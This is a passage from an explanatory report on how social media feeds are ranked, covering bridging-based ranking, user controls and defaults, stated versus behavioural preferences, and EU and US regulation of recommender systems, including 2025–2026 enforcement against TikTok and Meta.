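Ranking by the average puts the insult first, while ranking by the lower figure puts the budget first. The accurate report comes last either way, because one side doesn't want to hear it. Bridging can therefore reduce hostility but also hide true and important news. Its designers also have to choose which divide to bridge, and a post that matters greatly to a small minority may rank low whichever they choose.

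Twitter used this approach for notes that users write to correct or explain tweets. Cunningham and colleagues report that notes with support from a more diverse group scored higher on helpfulness and on correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments attracting a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. These findings suggest that approval from a diverse group is a useful sign of quality, but they don't show what happens when a whole feed is ranked by it.

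The closest experimental evidence is the six-month test on Facebook, Reddit and X. One of its five alternative feeds added political posts likely to appeal to both parties. Across all five feeds, the effect on polarisation was small. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the non-profit social network Sparkable already gives more visibility to posts rated highly by people who have disagreed on other subjects.

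### Settings and buttons

User controls seem to avoid the need to guess what people want, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users used controls other than following accounts. Research on Twitter found that between 1 and 10 per cent of users opted out of the ranked feed.

The default setting matters much more. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so. When it hid them by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Neither figure shows how many people wanted likes hidden, because some in each group probably never thought about the setting. Offering a better feed as an option may therefore change little, while making it the default largely makes the choice for users.

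Controls can still help people who don't use them, because a model can be trained on other users' choices. Meta has noted that some users like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of content, which a model trained on likes would miss. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the "X" that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

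Because people also use reports and blocks to influence others' feeds, some platforms limit how much these signals count, or give more weight to users with a good record.

### Honesty, narrow feeds and who chooses the weights

Critics of surveys argue that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than their answers are, because people can say they want serious journalism without spending any time reading it. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking people to design a feed for someone else, but people may be even more high-minded when choosing for others.

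Behaviour isn't a neutral record of what people want either, since they act on impulse and can choose only from what the feed shows them. Researchers can compare behaviour with survey answers by testing which better predicts something else that matters. In Bakhshi and colleagues' data, some answers predicted return visits better than behaviour alone did, so they contained useful information. A stronger test would let people try a feed based on behaviour and one based on their answers for a month each, and then choose which to keep.

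Another worry is that people will use stated preferences to shut out whatever they disagree with. Kim and colleagues' participants did not do this, but in the Twitter audit, the timelines Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences contained fewer tweets from the other side. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can move a value from its usual level. For example, a platform might let someone reduce posts about tradition only to the level of the lowest tenth of feeds. It could also add posts that express opposing values but have broad approval.

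Designers still influence the result under all of these methods, because someone has to write the survey question, list the values, set the default weights and decide how much these inputs count relative to predicted clicks. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial change. They cite former Facebook employees who say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Publishing the question, the alternatives tested and the weight given to the answers would make this practice easier to spot.

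### European law

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms, except small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing the parameters. The DSA does not prescribe a ranking objective. Article 27 also doesn't mention numerical weights, so a platform might comply without publishing a formula like the one X published.

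Article 38 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommendation systems must have at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. These platforms must also assess the serious risks their systems create, including risks to minors and to mental health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

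A feed without profiling could show everyone the same highly rated posts, but platforms often offer a chronological one. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, probably in part because the ordinary ranking included quality scores. The low use of such options on Twitter suggests that Article 38 changes little for most people. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the default feed after they had chosen one without profiling. Meta said it would appeal.

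In February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design, including its endless scrolling, broke the law (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, covering autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. Meta disputes these and points to its time limits and parental controls for teenagers (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*).

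On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its "For You" feed would draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

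The European Commission has suggested changes to the target and signals TikTok uses for its feed, according to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). TikTok could rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, and make its controls easier to use. The Commission also found that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed.

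Dropping viewing time from its ranking would be a large change for TikTok, where videos play automatically, because the app can record a viewing time for every view but few views lead to a like. The change could help someone who lingers on videos about loneliness without wanting more of them. But if TikTok relied on likes and shares instead, it would still be ranking by engagement, and users who rarely like or share videos would get less personalised feeds.

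If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Such cases can take a year or more. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue ticks, advertising archive and access for researchers, not its ranking, as *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában?*, an article on the Hungarian business news site Economx, explains.

### American laws and court rulings

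The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA, but some states restrict feeds for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, require a parent's consent before a platform shows someone under 18 a feed that selects posts using information about that user or their device. Exceptions include posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

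These laws restrict the data a feed uses more than they restrict its objective. A platform could apparently still show every child the posts with the highest overall click-through rate. That feed would be less personalised, but it would still reward misleading headlines.

Lawsuits have put pressure on platforms too. In 2026, Duffy reports, two American juries found that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users, in cases about many of the features the Commission criticised. In September, TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to AFP.

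Technology companies have challenged state laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own content standards. The Court left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the whole of California's law restricting personalised feeds, but it did block a rule about displaying like counts. A platform that ranks partly by its own standards of quality may therefore have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that ranks only by predicted engagement.
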